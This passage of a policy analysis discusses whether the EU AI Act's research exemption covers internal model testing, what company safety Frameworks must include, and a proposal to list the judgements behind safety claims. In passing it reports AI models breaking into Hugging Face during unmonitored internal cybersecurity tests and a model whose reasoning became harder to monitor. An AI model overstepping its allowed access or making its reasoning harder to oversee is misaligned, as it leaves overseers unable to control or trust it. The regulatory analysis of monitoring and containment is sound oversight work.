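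OpenAI's conduct may count against a broad reading of the exemption. Euractiv reports that the company notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. OpenAI might have done so out of caution, without accepting that it had to, but it would then need to explain why it treated an exempt activity as reportable.

The Commission's case is strongest for models that a company has released or later releases, and weakest for the research model. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission may be able to avoid the weakness in its case by tying this failure to the released models, for example because OpenAI had not considered that a model it sold could act together with a research model during a test. Only the EU's courts can settle the question, and no case has reached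 them yet.

### What the answer means for a Framework

If the exemption covers all internal testing, a company outside the Code could satisfy Article 55 with a document that covers its models only from release onward. The company would not have to describe how it isolates test environments or monitors research models. Signatories have promised more, but one that left research models out of its Framework would not necessarily breach the Act, and the AI Office could threaten it with little more than losing the benefits of signing.

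If the exemption ends once a company releases the model, every provider would need procedures that start much earlier and cover containment, the protection of weights during training and the monitoring of tests, at least for any model it might sell. In practice that would include nearly all its large models, because a company often doesn't know at the start of training which ones it will release. OpenAI says publicly that it applies its process to internal models only "in some cases", which would then look too narrow for the Act as well as for the Code.

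If the Act also covers models that never reach customers, the Framework becomes more important than the Model Report, because an internal model might never have a Model Report. The Framework could then be the AI Office's only source on how the company controls the model. The Code's timetable would also fit these models badly, since the deadline for confirming a Framework depends on a notification or a release date.

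A company that wants to comply under all three readings should write its Framework for the broadest one. This may add little work for large American developers, because California's law already requires them to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Choices that documents do not reveal

Even if the AI Office can obtain every document about a model, it may miss some of the decisions that made the model look safe. Martino Lena argues that access is only a first step, because a safety claim depends on judgements about what counts as safe, what makes a test conclusive and when to stop testing. Companies often present these judgements as technical methods, so readers have no reason to question them. One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as successes.

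In one of her other two examples, OpenAI released Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. More evidence could show how much harder monitoring had become, but not how much loss is tolerable. In the other, Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that both decisions may have been made in good faith, but objects that outside testing should not depend on a company's good faith.

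She wants the AI Office to publish a list of such judgements, which she calls a taxonomy. It could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Companies would have to explain their decisions but could still decide as they liked. The AI Office could then see where companies agree, which ones consistently differ from the rest, and why. She thinks the Office could draft a first version without waiting for companies, since all three of her examples come from public documents.

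The July break-in shows how the list might help. OpenAI did not run its monitors on the cybersecurity tests. If the list had included a step such as "decide which internal runs to monitor", OpenAI would have had to state and defend that choice before the tests, and the AI Office could have compared it with what other companies do.

But someone would have had to think of including that step. A list based on past cases will tend to miss the choices that cause the next accident, particularly when companies change their methods every few months. Companies could also answer with stock phrases such as "we balanced safety and usefulness", which names a principle but reveals nothing about the choice. The proposal sets no standard for a good answer, a weakness the Code's duty to justify risk tiers already has.

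Technical choices are also hard to separate from value judgements. For example, the number of attempts a model gets at a hacking challenge can determine whether the model reaches a threshold, though it looks like a detail of the method. Companies would have to explain hundreds of choices for each model if the list included every one of this kind, and a safety staff of about 40 would have to read the explanations. A list of only the obvious ones would leave out many of the choices that Martino Lena is worried about.

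Another drawback of her plan to introduce the list through the next revision of the Code is that Meta and the Chinese developers could ignore it, and a signatory that disliked it could decline to sign the new version. The AI Office could start sooner and reach more companies by putting a few of the questions into its requests under Article 91. For example, it could ask each provider how it scores refusals and which internal tests it monitors. The answers would be confidential, so the public could not contest them, and public challenge is a large part of what Martino Lena wants. But companies would have to answer, and the Commission could fine them for misleading replies.

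The AI Office cannot tell from a list or a questionnaire whether the answers are true. To check them, it needs to test models itself, and there are signs that it is preparing to. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Evaluators who worked alongside developers could see many of these choices as they were made, including those that nobody had thought to list.
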